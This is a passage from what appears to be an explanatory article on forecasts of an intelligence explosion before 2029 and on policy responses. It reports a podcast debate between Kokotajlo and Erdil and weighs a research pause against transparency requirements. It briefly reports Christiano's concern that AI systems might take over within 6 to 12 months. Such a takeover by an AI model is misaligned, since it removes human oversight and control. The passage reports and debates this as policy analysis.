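The two responses are compatible, because one is about how likely the fast scenario is and the other is about what to do if it is likely enough to matter. Kokotajlo debated this in a November 2026 podcast with Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either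 case.

The exact probability matters more for measures that require large sacrifices. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, because AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Pausing would sacrifice a great deal if progress were going to slow down anyway. Requiring companies to report how far AI has automated their research would sacrifice much less, and the reports would help show which forecast is right. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether to set fixed limits on automated AI research, but almost all favoured transparency measures.
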